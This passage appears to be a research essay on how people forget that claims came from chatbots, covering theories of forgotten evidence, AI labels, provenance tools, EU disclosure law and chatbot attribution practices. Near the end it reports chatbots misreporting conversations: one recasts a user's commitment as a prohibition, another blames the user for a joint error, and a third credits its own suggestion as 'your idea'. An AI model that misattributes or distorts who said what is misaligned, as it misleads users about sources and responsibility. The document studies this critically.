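In his 1986 book *Change in View*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people can't keep track of all their reasons and shouldn't try. Feldman (1989) sets out the argument in a review. People forget most of their original justifications, so if they had to drop every belief whose justification they had forgotten, they would have to drop most of what they believe. Trying harder to remember would only clutter their minds with information they don't need. Harman concluded that people should abandon a belief only when they positively believe that their reasons for it were bad. By this rule, the manager may go on believing the claim about trays.

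Peter Gärdenfors, another philosopher, thought that tracking sources takes far more effort than it is worth, because people seldom learn that a justification was bad. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, objects that Gärdenfors never worked out how much effort it takes. Doyle, a computer scientist, had built a program that records the reasons for each piece of information and uses them to revise the information it stores. He accepts that people don't work this way, but points out that they might do better with a tool that does.

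Harman's argument is incomplete even for unaided human memory. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, warns against inferring that one method of revising beliefs must be rational because its rival is too hard. Feldman objects that people who lose their original justification often acquire a new one. He no longer knew how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that he was usually right about prominent politicians and that nobody had recently corrected him. But if he believed that next Sunday's picnic would be sunny, with neither a forecast nor a similar track record to go on, he would consider the belief unjustified.

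The manager's claim about trays is more like the picnic example than the governor example. She read it three weeks ago, has never tested it, and has no track record of being right about canteens. If she had repeated it to several catering managers and none had objected, she would have a new reason to believe it.

### Sally and the broccoli

Alvin Goldman described the best-known case in 1999. Sally read in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is healthy. A year later she still believes it but no longer remembers where she learned it. Goldman considers her belief justified. In his second version, Sally read the claim in the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid, and has also forgotten where she read it. Goldman considers this belief unjustified, although it seems just as trustworthy to her.

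Philosophers who agree with him usually think that memory preserves whatever justification a belief had at the start and adds none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* quotes one of them, Jackson: "garbage in, garbage out". This view explains why people can keep so many well-founded beliefs without remembering the evidence. The main objection concerns what the tabloid reader should do now. Dogramaci points out in *Forget and Forgive* that someone in her position knows nothing that counts against the belief, so she must either keep an irrational belief or change her mind for no reason.

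Other philosophers look only at the evidence a person has now. A lecture handout from Harvard University (2025) lists what they can appeal to: how vivid the memory is, how confident it feels, any supporting evidence that comes readily to mind, and what the person believes about the reliability of memory in general. Both versions of Sally can have all of these, so both beliefs would be justified. The main objection is that a bad belief can then become justified just because the person forgets how they formed it. Dogramaci's example is Joe, a coffee addict who knowingly talks himself into believing that coffee is healthy because he wants it to be true. On this view, his belief would become rational once he forgot doing this. He can't easily defend the belief by citing his memory's good record, since he would have to rely on memory to establish that record.

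Sakuragi (2024), in *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence*, defends the present-evidence view by denying that the two Sallys are alike. In his account, keeping a belief depends on many related dispositions, which also support the belief after its evidence is forgotten, provided it began with good evidence. But a chatbot's false claim can fit well with what a person already knows, so it isn't clear that this kind of support would separate good claims from bad ones.

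Dogramaci would excuse Joe. He argues that people criticize each other's irrational beliefs so that they can rely on what others tell them, and that criticism does no good once the believer has lost track of what he did wrong. This would excuse the manager in the budget meeting, but not her careless acceptance of the claim on the day of the chat, when she still knew where it came from.

The two sides disagree about whether Sally is being reasonable, and Dogramaci notes that many of them simply report opposite intuitions. Forgetting the source doesn't change how likely a claim is to be true, but it does limit what readers can do with the claim. If seven in ten of a tabloid's health claims are right, the same seven are still right after readers forget where they read them.

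### Sources as answers to other people

The manager can no longer tell her colleagues where the claim came from. In *Why do we remember?*, Mahr and Csibra propose that people remember sources mainly so they can tell others where their beliefs came from. They agree with Harman that people can't store the reasons for every belief, but add that people don't need to, since they can adjust their confidence as evidence arrives and then discard the evidence. But other people can't see how someone arrived at a belief, and may want a reason to accept it.

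In Mahr and Csibra's example, Jenny worries that she and John left the oven on, and John replies that he remembers turning it off. This is more reassuring than "It's off", because he takes responsibility for knowing this firsthand. Someone who only heard about the oven can pass that responsibility on only if she can say who told her. They also cite the philosopher Jennifer Nagel's observation that people treat seeing something as better grounds than hearing about it, even though an expert's word is sometimes more reliable than one's own eyes. This preference would be odd if people tracked sources purely to be accurate.

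Mahr and Csibra's proposal is about memory for events in one's own life, such as the chat itself, rather than memory for facts. It is also controversial. In *Why episodic memory may not be for communication*, De Brigard and Gessell (2018) object that some kinds of imagining share the feature Mahr and Csibra consider unique to remembering, that the theory doesn't fit some of the neuropsychological evidence, and that there are simpler evolutionary explanations.

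An experiment with children gives the proposal modest support. In *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance*, Mahr, Mascaro and colleagues (2021) tested 100 three- and four-year-olds. The children either looked into a box or heard from an adult what was in it. A puppet then asked them about the contents, agreed or disagreed with their answer, and asked, "How do you know?" Four-year-olds named the source more accurately if the puppet had disagreed. Disagreement made no difference when the puppet asked whether they had seen the object or been told about it, and it didn't help three-year-olds.

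The four-year-olds apparently had the information whether or not anybody doubted them, but tried harder to retrieve it when somebody did. They also had to remember it only briefly. A colleague's doubts might make the manager search her memory too, but after three weeks the memory may be gone. If she then vouches for the claim, her colleagues may believe it because they trust her, without being able to decide for themselves how far to trust a chatbot.

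### Weak claims among strong ones

Forgetting sources also makes it harder to decide which beliefs to check. Suppose the manager has 100 beliefs about running a canteen, 80 from a trade handbook that is right 95% of the time and 20 from a chatbot that is right 70% of the time on this subject. These figures are invented, and the chatbot could just as well be the better source. On average, 76 of the beliefs from the handbook and 14 of those from the chatbot are true, for a total of 90.

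If she has forgotten which claim came from where, the best she can do is treat each as 90% likely to be true. That is correct on average, so she will not notice anything wrong with her overall record. But she is too confident in 20 claims and not confident enough in the other 80.

The table shows what this costs her if she has time to check 20 claims and a check always reveals an error.

| What she remembers | Claims she checks | Errors she finds | Errors that remain |
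|---|---|---|---|
| All the sources | The chatbot's 20 | 6 | 4 |
| None of the sources | 20 at random | 2 | 8 |

If she normally looks up claims she considers less than 85% likely to be true, she would check all 20 of the chatbot's claims when she knew their source. Without the source, she would consider each claim 90% likely to be true and check none of them. With a threshold of 93%, she would check all 100, including 80 she could have relied on.

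In reality she could still judge some claims by how plausible they sound. Remembering only that a claim came from a chatbot may also not be enough. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time about food waste in general but 70% of the time about local regulations, she also needs to remember what she asked.

### Corrections that miss their target

Now suppose the manager reads that the chatbot has often misreported studies of school canteens. Under Harman's rule, she should give up, or at least check, the beliefs that rest on its answers. If she remembers which 20 those are, she can check them and find all six errors. If she remembers the source of only half of them, and does so equally well for true and false claims, she will find about three errors and keep the other three. If she remembers none of the sources, she has to check all 100 beliefs or ignore what she read. She may also mistakenly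 attribute some of the handbook's claims to the chatbot and discard good information.

Harman's rule works only if people can tell which beliefs the bad news affects. Gärdenfors's argument that keeping track of justifications isn't worth the effort is also weaker here, because he assumed that people rarely learn that a justification was bad. One report about a chatbot can undermine hundreds of a heavy user's beliefs. Doyle's program could trace all the conclusions that depended on a withdrawn reason, but people have to do this from memory.

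Information can go on affecting people's judgments even after someone has retracted it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) describes two explanations, which may both be true. People may recall the original claim but not the retraction. Or they may have built the claim into their understanding of what happened and never fully revised that understanding, particularly if removing the claim would leave the event unexplained. In earlier studies, retractions worked better when they supplied another explanation for the event, though even these often failed to remove the effect completely.

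Hey and her co-authors had 435 people read an invented news report about a waterworks that had shut down after many fish died. The report first accused a company of dumping toxic chemicals and later retracted the accusation. Each statement came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned how credible the source was just before each statement, and others only afterwards. The researchers asked participants how they understood the event after reading the accusation and again after reading the retraction. They later measured how far participants still agreed with the accusation.

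Participants who knew beforehand how credible the sources were were influenced more by credible ones, whether these made the accusation or retracted it. Their understanding of the event after the retraction fully accounted for the effect of the accuser's credibility and partly for the effect of the retractor's. When participants learned about credibility only afterwards, the sources' credibility had no effect on how much they still believed the accusation. Hey and colleagues take this as strong support for the second explanation, although that explanation didn't account for all their results.

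This means that someone who learns late that a chatbot is unreliable may remember well which claims it made and still not revise the conclusions she drew from them. However, the participants were reading about one invented event and had no particular reason to reconsider it. The studies of repeated statements suggest that telling the manager that removing trays doesn't reduce waste should help more than a general notice that the chatbot makes mistakes.

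### One source counted twice

The manager can also mistake one piece of evidence for two. Suppose she starts undecided about the trays, at odds of 1:1, and the chatbot is four times as likely to make such a claim if it is true as if it is false. Its answer multiplies the odds by 4, to 4:1, or a probability of 80%.

A few weeks later she asks the chatbot again and gets the same answer. She has forgotten the first chat but has a feeling that she read about trays in a magazine, so she thinks she now has two independent sources. She multiplies the odds by 4 again and gets 16:1, or 94%. But the second answer adds little or nothing, so she should have stayed at about 80%. Her calculation would be right if the magazine article existed and its author had not relied on the same information. If she makes this mistake with 100 such claims, she will expect about six to be false, when about 20 are.

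The error also makes her slower to change her mind. Dogramaci points out that people interpret new evidence in light of what they already believe, so an unfounded belief can distort later beliefs. Suppose a neighboring school tries removing its trays, and the result is four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. This should bring the manager back from 4:1 to 1:1, or 50%. But because she started from 16:1, she only comes down to 4:1 and remains 80% sure.

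Several of the errors described earlier could lead people to count evidence twice. Readers of stories thought they had already known facts they had just learned, and some participants in a survey thought they had seen its invented headlines elsewhere. A colleague who heard about the trays from the manager might also repeat the claim to her months later, and she might count it as new evidence. Remembering both sources doesn't always prevent double counting, because two chatbots may have learned the claim from the same web page. People then need to know where their sources got it.

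### When the chatbot is the better source

These drawbacks have to be weighed against what people gain by believing a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and the manager would otherwise rely on hearsay that is right 75% of the time. If she accepts the chatbot's answers to 100 questions, she ends up with about 90 true beliefs instead of 75. Forgetting that the chatbot was the source doesn't make any of the 15 additional true beliefs false.

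Forgetting the source could even make her confidence more accurate. If she distrusts chatbots, she might give their claims a 60% chance of being true when they are right 90% of the time. Once she forgets where the claims came from, she might trust them as much as the rest of what she knows, at perhaps 80%, which is closer to their actual accuracy.

But the 15 additional true beliefs come from accepting the chatbot's answers, and she would also have them if she remembered the source. Forgetting the source still causes problems when the chatbot is more accurate. If the chatbot is more reliable than her other sources, its claims make theirs look more reliable than they are. Counting the chatbot twice can also be a proportionally larger mistake the more accurate it is. A source that raises a claim's probability from 50% to 95% multiplies its odds by 19, and counting that source twice gives odds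 of 361:1, or 99.7%. The manager would then expect about three errors in 1,000 claims, when there are about 50.

Harman is right that most sources aren't worth remembering. Someone who asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg will soon find out whether the answer was any good. But the manager has reason to remember where she got the claim about trays. She can't test it as easily before the school spends money on it, she wants to combine it with other evidence, and her colleagues are entitled to ask for its source.

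## Labels, records and layouts that help people remember the source

If the manager's colleagues ask where the claim about trays came from, software could help her answer in two ways. It could help her remember that the claim came from the chatbot, for example by showing the chatbot's answer in a special color. Or it could keep a record, so that she can look up the source instead of remembering it. A record stays accurate for years, but it helps her only if she thinks to check it.

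### Better memory or different guesses

An interface can seem to improve memory when it only changes how people guess. The first row of the table below is based on Zindulka and colleagues' estimates of memory and guessing for ideas.

The other two rows show what hypothetical interfaces might do. One raises memory for the source of ideas from 39% to 62%, the level participants reached for sentences. The other leaves memory unchanged but makes people guess "AI" 70% of the time instead of 43%. A pop-up asking "Did an AI help with this?" might have this effect.

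| Per 100 ideas of each kind | AI's ideas claimed as one's own | Own ideas credited to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 30 | 23 |
| Better memory | 19 | 14 |
| More guesses of "AI" | 16 | 37 |

Researchers have to count both the AI's ideas that people claim as their own and the people's own ideas that they credit to the AI. A study that counted only the first error would favor the pop-up, even though users would credit the AI with more than a third of their own ideas.

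### A different look or place for AI text

Zindulka and colleagues suggest that AI text could have its own colors, animations or ways of interacting, to give people more details for telling the sources apart. They also suggest that designers could keep the boundaries between tools visible instead of blending AI suggestions into a document.

They did not test these ideas. Landau and Marsh's puzzle experiments offer indirect support, because people claimed fewer of a partner's solutions as their own when the researchers made the two sets easier to tell apart. But a color helps the manager only if she notices it, remembers it with the claim, and still knows that it meant "AI".

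Putting the chatbot in a separate panel is evidently not enough to make people remember which ideas came from it. Zindulka and colleagues' participants used a chatbot in a side panel and pasted its keywords into fields beside it. A week later, they still claimed as their own most of the chatbot's ideas that they had put into their own sentences. This isn't a fair test of separate panels, because nobody used a different layout for comparison and the pasted keywords were in the same kind of field as the participants' own.

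Color shows the source of wording better than the source of ideas. If the manager reads the recommendation in blue and then types her own sentence about trays, her sentence will be black. The color could still help her remember reading the recommendation, but she has no reason to think of it when she sees her own sentence.

To test whether color helps people remember the source, researchers would have to show participants the sentences later in plain black. If the blue were still there, participants could identify the source from the color without remembering it. That would help someone working on a real document, but the color would then serve as a record.

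### Labels for whole chats and single claims

A label gives the source in words, so the user doesn't have to remember what a color meant. One notice for a whole chat takes up little space, but it may be several screens away when she reads the claim that matters. A label on each claim gives her more chances to connect the claim with its source.

Within a single chat, every claim would have the same label, and a user would probably soon stop reading it. Labels on single claims should be more useful where AI text appears next to other text, as in a shared document or on a search page. Even there, people may forget the labels, as students in Bell and colleagues' study forgot most of the labels on brand statements.

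If the label comes before the claim, the manager knows the source as she reads and can store the two together in memory. Research on persuasion also supports putting the label first, because reasons to doubt a claim seem to fade sooner when people learn them after the claim. But that research measured belief rather than memory for the source, and none of the chatbot studies described here tested whether the label's position affects source memory.

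A disclaimer may also fail to create doubt to begin with. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues had a chatbot give information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. In a study with 508 participants, a disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information.

### How labels change what people believe

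Even a label that people remember can do harm if it makes them misjudge the content. In Lin and Zhang's experiment, an AI label made false science texts seem more credible and true ones less so. According to The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible*, the researchers used GPT-4 to write eight posts in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo, on subjects such as food safety and heart health. Some were accurate and others imitated common rumors. The label above the text read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI."

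Lin and Zhang suggest that readers may take the label as a sign of objectivity, because many people expect machines to be more factual than humans. Readers may also doubt a machine's ability to explain something complicated, which would hurt the accurate posts. The size of both effects depended on participants' attitudes to AI, but little on their involvement in the subject. The study used only eight posts, so the result could depend partly on the particular rumors. The word "detected" also suggests that somebody had tried to hide the use of AI, so a neutral label might work differently.

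*The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* found a different drawback of labels. In this 2024 study, 1,641 participants rated news items, travel tips, health advice or jokes. People had written all the texts, but the researchers randomly labeled them as the work of a human, a human with AI assistance, or an AI. Participants were less satisfied with texts they thought involved AI. They also considered the creator less qualified and thought less effort had gone into the text. The labels did not affect how original, trustworthy or well presented they found the content.

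The two experiments had conflicting results on whether a label changes the credibility of accurate content. They used different texts, labels and subjects, so either result may hold only in its own setting. The 2024 study gives writers a reason to leave out a label that readers might find useful, because readers may think less of a writer who includes one, even if they judge the text no differently.

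The wording of a label also matters. In research described in Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, people found messages labeled "AI-generated" less credible than those labeled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced", so a writer who wants to be believed will prefer the milder terms. But the manager couldn't tell from "AI-assisted" whether the chatbot had supplied the claim about trays or only corrected the spelling.

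These experiments measured reactions to a label people had just seen. If the effects last, remembering the label better would help preserve them. Readers who rejected a sound claim or believed a rumor because it was labeled as AI-written would have more reason to keep doing so. A label that helps people remember the source therefore doesn't necessarily make their beliefs more accurate.

### A question at the moment of reuse

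Software could also prompt people to name the source of a claim before they use it. When the manager pastes a sentence into her slides, it might show the question "Where is this from?" She would then have to think about the source instead of relying on a quick impression. Such questions have stopped people from mistaking suggested details for things they saw, at least when their memories were fresh.

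But asking people about the source can't restore a memory they have lost. Participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study made their errors even though the researchers asked them directly.

The software also couldn't reduce interruptions by asking only when users feel unsure, because people who have reworded a chatbot's ideas are about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

A better prompt would show the manager evidence, such as an old chatbot answer that resembles her sentence. In 2023, the developers of HaLLMark, an experimental writing tool, tried comparing writers' revised text with the AI's answers, and also tried a program that detects AI writing. They gave up on both methods because experts found them too unreliable, and they feared that false alarms would undermine writers' trust. Today's models can probably match ideas better, but a wrong match would still give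 the user a false source, and the record would make it look authoritative.

### Records that people can look up

The simplest record is the chat history. If the manager searches hers for "trays", she can find the chatbot's answer even if she doesn't remember that the claim came from there. But she has to suspect that it came from a chatbot, know which one, and still have access to the chat. The history also doesn't show which of the chatbot's suggestions ended up in her documents.

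*The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque et al., 2023) describes a tool that links a writer's text to her exchanges with GPT-4. She sends requests in one panel of the screen, and HaLLMark stores each request and its answer on a card. When she pastes part of an answer into her text, those words turn orange and link to the card. A timeline shows when she asked for help, and a pie chart shows how much of the text the AI wrote. If the AI influenced a passage without supplying the words, she can mark it green by hand.

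Thirteen creative writers each spent 20 minutes on a short story with HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another with a plainer editor, which also listed their prompts and GPT-4's answers. They then rated both tools from 1 to 7.

| Question | Plain editor | HaLLMark |
|---|---|---|
| How comfortable would you be publishing the story under your name? | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| How much would the tool help you tell others about your AI use? | 3.1 | 6.3 |
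| How much would it help you follow a policy on AI writing? | 2.8 | 6.0 |

The difference in the first row is uncertain with so few writers, but the other two are large. One participant said that HaLLMark made them less confused about what they had written and what the AI had, but they had the colors on screen while writing. The study shows how the writers felt about their work but not what they remembered, because the researchers never asked them to identify the AI's contributions without the record.

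The finished stories contained 3.5% AI-written text when writers used HaLLMark and 13.7% when they used the plain editor. Writers sent about as many prompts with either tool, so seeing how much text came from AI may not have made them rely on it less. HaLLMark removes the orange highlighting from any AI text that the writer rewrites, and the researchers left such text out of their count. One participant said the highlighting encouraged them to modify the AI's text.

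Some of the difference may therefore be AI text that the writers reworded. They marked another 3.0% of their HaLLMark stories as AI-influenced, which accounts for less than a third of the difference. If the colors do lead people to rewrite more, HaLLMark could worsen their unaided memory of what came from the AI, because reworking someone else's idea is what most often leads people to claim it as their own.

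A record that tracks only wording can also give the wrong source for an idea that has been rewritten. If Zindulka and colleagues' participants had used such a record to decide who had each idea, they would have been right when the idea and the sentence came from the same source and wrong in the two mixed cases, or right about 50% of the time overall. From memory, they were right 65.8% of the time. HaLLMark's cards would work better here than its colors because they keep the AI's original answer, but the writer would have to go back and read them.

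Recording ideas separately might close this gap. Zindulka and colleagues describe IdeationWeb, a brainstorming tool by Shen and colleagues that arranges ideas in a kind of mind map and shows the user's ideas in different colors from the AI's. They also list iA Writer, a commercial writing app, among existing tools for detecting or tracking AI use.

They cite no test of whether any of these tools helps people remember a source. They note that HaLLMark's designers had accountability, ownership and outside policies in mind, not memory. They also discuss a survey of research on 115 writing tools, which covers users' long-term feelings of ownership, trust and transparency but doesn't mention memory.

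Records also have drawbacks. Two of the 13 writers wanted to be able to switch off the highlighting because it could become distracting over time. Others worried that readers would judge a story by its percentage of AI text, or that writers would become nervous about using AI at all. Hoque and colleagues warn that publishers could use such tools for surveillance. They let writers edit the record, which protects writers from surveillance but makes the record weak evidence in a dispute.

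### The advice of Zindulka and colleagues

Their data best support the advice that people should not rely on memory when they have to disclose their use of AI. In the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka calls it unrealistic to expect students to report from memory how they used AI in their coursework, and recommends documenting the work from the start. The delay before disclosure can be much longer than the week in the experiment. A journal may ask about a manuscript drafted before the disclosure rule existed, and a court may ask months after a filing.

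Zindulka and colleagues also advise designers to make authorship visible, for instance with a revision history that highlights what a person wrote and what an AI suggested. No participant in their experiment had such a history, so the experiment shows why people might need one but not whether it works. The researchers also recommend that writers note where the underlying ideas came from. HaLLMark users have to note this themselves, and the experiment's results suggest that they should do it immediately.

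They advise keeping workflows consistent, so that the same source supplies both the idea and the wording. The evidence only partly supports this, because much of the benefit they found may come from guessing. It would also make little sense for the manager to let the chatbot write her whole proposal just to remember who thought of it.

Another version of the advice is to use AI only for certain tasks, or to keep idea generation in one part of the interface and editing in another. This could help even someone with a poor memory. If the manager uses the chatbot only for proofreading, she can infer that the ideas in her proposals came from her or her colleagues. The experiment couldn't test such a rule because every participant switched between working alone and working with AI at both stages.

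The rule would also fail if the chatbot didn't follow it. Zindulka and colleagues note that a chatbot asked to proofread a text may suggest changes to its content as well. It would then be giving the user new ideas, which, under her rule, it should never do.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required some disclosure since August 2, 2026. Companies that provide chatbots must design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that software can detect.

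A late amendment gave providers with systems already on the market before August 2 until December 2, 2026, to add the marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026). Both dates have now passed. Violations can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The table applies the guidelines to the manager, assuming she works in the EU.

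| Situation | What Article 50 requires | What people see |
|---|---|---|
| She opens a public chatbot | A notice, unless the AI is obvious | Usually one notice at the start |
| She and other trained staff use the school's own AI assistant | Probably no notice, because the AI is obvious to them | Possibly nothing |
| The chatbot writes her a paragraph | A mark that software can read | Nothing, unless someone uses a detection tool |
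| The school publishes AI text on a matter of public interest without review | A visible label | A label |
| Someone at the school first checks the text's substance and the school takes editorial responsibility | No label | Possibly nothing |
| She repeats the claim in a meeting | Nothing | Nothing |

The University of Bayreuth's summary is therefore too broad when it says that the law requires disclosure for content created for commercial purposes. What Zindulka's students have to disclose depends on their university's rules, because the European Commission gives students who use AI for homework as an example of personal use, which is exempt from the law's duty to label published text.

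Under the guidelines, the duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI also does not cover AI text completion. In the experiments with opinionated writing assistants, suggestions of this kind changed participants' views, and most participants did not notice a slant. They had noticed the AI, though, so telling them it was there would probably not have helped much.

Machine-readable marks do little for memory, because people have to wonder whether an AI wrote something before they check for a mark. The marks are also attached to the chatbot's wording, so they can't show that an idea came from a chatbot once someone has restated it in their own words.

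### What a first notice can do weeks later

The European Commission says one prominent notice before the first interaction is likely to be enough in most cases. It expects reminders in riskier cases, such as health or financial advice, AI companions, and systems that interact with children. It cites "banner blindness", people's tendency to stop seeing notices that appear too often, as its reason for not requiring reminders everywhere.

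These rules aim to help people judge an answer while they are reading it. A notice can help later memory mainly by preventing a mistake at the start. If the manager asked a supplier's online helpdesk about trays and thought a person had answered, she could never correctly remember the source as an AI. A notice would at least give her the right information to remember.

When she opens a chatbot herself, she already knows she is talking to an AI, so the notice adds little. Three weeks later, she has trouble connecting the claim about trays with that particular chat. A notice at the start contains nothing about trays, and she has probably seen the same one in every other chat. Even with a note directly below a single text, most readers of the nutrition text could not name an AI as the source minutes later.

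The notice could still help her infer later that the claim came from the chatbot, by reminding her that she has been using AI for her work on food waste. This would work best if she used the chatbot for little else.

An experiment could give some people one notice at the start of a chat, others a permanent badge, and others a label on each claim. Three weeks later, the researchers would mix the chatbot's claims with new claims and claims from human sources, and ask participants where each came from. They would need the human sources to tell whether people remembered the AI better or were just more likely to guess it. They should also let some participants search their chat history, because that might help more than any label.

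## What a chatbot could say or hold back to keep sources clear

A notice at the start of a chat can't mention trays, but the chatbot can say in its answers where the idea of removing them came from. The table shows seven ways to do this, with made-up answers to the business manager.

| Behavior | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the user's view first | "Here are ten ways to cut waste." | "What have you thought of so far? I'll add to your list." |
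| Naming the outside source | "Canteens without trays waste less food." | "The catering handbook you uploaded reports less waste in canteens without trays." |
| Saying who had which idea | "Here is our finished proposal." | "Here is the proposal. You suggested smaller portions, and I suggested removing the trays." |
| Not calling its own suggestion "your idea" | "Your idea of removing the trays is excellent." | "Removing the trays, which I suggested on Monday, could work." |
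| Not confirming an unverified recollection | "Yes, there were half-full plates everywhere." | "I can't know what you saw. Did you take notes or photos?" |
| Giving the reason for doubt with the claim | "Removing trays cuts waste." | "Removing trays may not help you, because the trials I know of were in self-service canteens." |
| Correcting its own old error | "Removing the trays won't save much." | "I told you last month that removing the trays would halve your waste. That was wrong." |

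The main experiments on source memory and AI text did not test these behaviors. Zindulka and colleagues, for example, did not vary how their chatbot talked about its contributions. Most of the support for them therefore comes from research on human memory and from experiments on learning with a chatbot.

### Asking before answering

If the manager lists her own ideas before she reads the chatbot's, she will have memories of thinking them up herself, and the chat will have a record of them. A record like this could be useful for opinions too, since people who wrote with an opinionated assistant later misremembered their old opinions as closer to its position than they had been.

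Several recent experiments have tried to make chatbot users do more of the thinking. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants worked through a set of learning tasks and then answered six test questions without AI. Some of those who had an AI assistant for the tasks also received metacognitive feedback, which is meant to make people think about their own thinking. Those who received the feedback had the assistant solve a smaller share of the tasks and later did better on the test. Rewarding effort had no significant effect on either measure. Using the assistant without feedback did not reliably lower test scores compared with having no AI, so the feedback may have improved learning rather than reversed a harm caused by the assistant.

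*HelpCoach* (2026) describes a tool that coaches learners to ask a chatbot specific questions. The researchers expected it to help because the chatbot would give learners only the help they needed. Learners did benefit, but the researchers found no evidence that more targeted answers were the reason. One participant complained of asking for a hint and getting the full answer. Working out what to ask may be useful in itself, which supports having the chatbot ask the manager exactly what she wants to know.

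These experiments measured learning, and someone can learn to solve a problem without remembering who first solved it. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared ChatGPT with Elenchus, a chatbot that asks questions and leaves the writing to the user, and with another that supplies one sentence at a time. In its memory test, participants had to pick out the exact sentence they had written from alternatives that included a paraphrase. This tests people's memory for their own wording, but a test of source memory would also need sentences that the chatbot had written.

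It also matters whether users do their thinking before or after they see the answer. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), one group restated the AI's output in their own words, another responded to counterarguments from the AI, and a third could use hints before seeing a full solution. Restating an answer may help people understand it, but Zindulka and colleagues' participants claimed as their own most of the chatbot's ideas that they had put into their own sentences. A chatbot that makes the manager explain its answer back to it could therefore teach her more about canteens but make her less likely to remember where she learned it. Asking for her ideas first avoids this risk, though it returns if she goes on to improve the chatbot's ideas.

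These measures take time and patience. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg doesn't want to give her own estimate first. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* suggests that when understanding matters, chatbots should make the reasoning harder to skip, which may be possible without making the answer harder to get.

### Naming the outside source

When the chatbot names the catering handbook in the same sentence as the claim, the manager reads the two together and is more likely to remember them together. She may never open a link at the bottom of the answer. The name is also more informative than a general AI label, and her colleagues can look up the handbook. But she may forget the name, as people forget labels.

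The manager might also remember the handbook and forget the chatbot. This does little harm if the chatbot reported the handbook correctly. If it didn't, she would credit a false claim to a respected source, and her colleagues would have less reason to check it than if she had said "a chatbot told me".

*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well 11 language models attribute quotations to their authors. Accuracy was low overall, and the models sometimes left the author out. All 11 credited White authors, and White men in particular, more accurately and omitted their names less often. The researchers controlled for how famous the authors were, so fame alone doesn't explain the gap.

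A chatbot that has the source open should attribute claims more accurately than one that has to recall who said something. The safest practice would be to name a source only when the chatbot has just consulted it, and to give the page. That makes answers slower and longer, and for many questions the user won't care where the information came from.

### Saying whose idea it was

People often mistake a chatbot's ideas for their own after putting them into words, and they sometimes credit the chatbot with their own ideas when it did the writing. The chatbot could prevent both errors by ending a joint draft with a line listing which ideas were the user's and which were its own. If the user keeps that line with the document, they also have a record they don't need to search for.

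The opposite can happen unintentionally. The manager pastes the suggestion about trays into her proposal and uploads the proposal a week later. The chatbot finds the suggestion in her document and praises "your idea". She has now received false information about the source from the only other participant in the original chat. Misleading information can distort people's memory of an event, so it could plausibly also distort their memory of who had an idea, but the experiments on events didn't test this.

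Once the manager has adopted the proposal, the chatbot can accurately call it "your plan," no matter who thought of it first.

It can be hard to separate a user's contributions from a chatbot's. Suppose a user complains that the trays are too large and the chatbot then recommends removing them. Saying "You pointed out that the trays were too large, and I suggested removing them" is more accurate than crediting either of them with the whole idea. But it takes more words, and people would soon tire of a chatbot that kept reminding them of its contributions. A single list of contributions at the end of a draft is less intrusive than a reminder in every answer.

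### Chatbots' own errors about who said what

Such a list helps only if it is accurate. The chatbot has an advantage over the manager, because a chat transcript records who wrote each message. But Bensen (2026), in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, describes two ways chatbots misreport a conversation even though the original messages are still in it.

A chatbot can change the meaning of what a user said when it restates it. During a coding session, Bensen wrote that "we will build back into the framework and unify it" later, but that today he needed to escape a loop. The chatbot agreed and offered a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'". Bensen reads this as turning his commitment into a prohibition.

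In the second, the chatbot loses track of its own part in the work. Bensen and a chatbot had written a document together, and he asked whether "we" were sneaking a different section into the methodology. The chatbot answered that "you've been sneaking theoretical content into a methods section", which blamed him alone for a joint mistake. A chatbot that did the same with a good suggestion would credit the user with its own idea.

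Bensen also showed the first exchange to models from ten families in 40 scripted sessions and asked them to assess it. None identified the reversal without help. He concludes that the error is hard to spot. But the chatbot may only have meant that unifying the framework was not part of that day's plan, in which case the models had less of an error to find. Bensen took both cases from his own chats and judged all the answers himself, so his paper can't show how often chatbots make these mistakes.

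Other research gives some reason to worry about long chats. As Bensen reports, Laban and colleagues found in 2025 that models' unreliability more than doubled in conversations with several turns and an incompletely specified task, and that models typically failed to recover after committing to a wrong assumption. The study measured task performance, not whether models remembered who had said what.

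Measuring that should be fairly easy. Researchers could take long conversations, ask the chatbot who first suggested each idea, and compare its answers with the transcript. As with people, they would have to count both kinds of error: crediting the user's ideas to the chatbot and crediting the chatbot's ideas to the user.

A chatbot can help people tell whose idea was whose even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose it correctly names the source of 90% of the ideas in a draft, and the manager always believes it. Zindulka and colleagues' participants correctly remembered the source of only 37.7% of the ideas that the chatbot had suggested and they had written up, so she would gain a lot on ideas like these. But they were right about 92.4% of the ideas they had thought of and written up alone, so on those she would do slightly worse than if she relied on her memory. She would also have the chatbot's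 answer to support each mistake. If the chatbot quoted the message in which an idea first appeared, she could check its answer.

### Recollections the chatbot can't check

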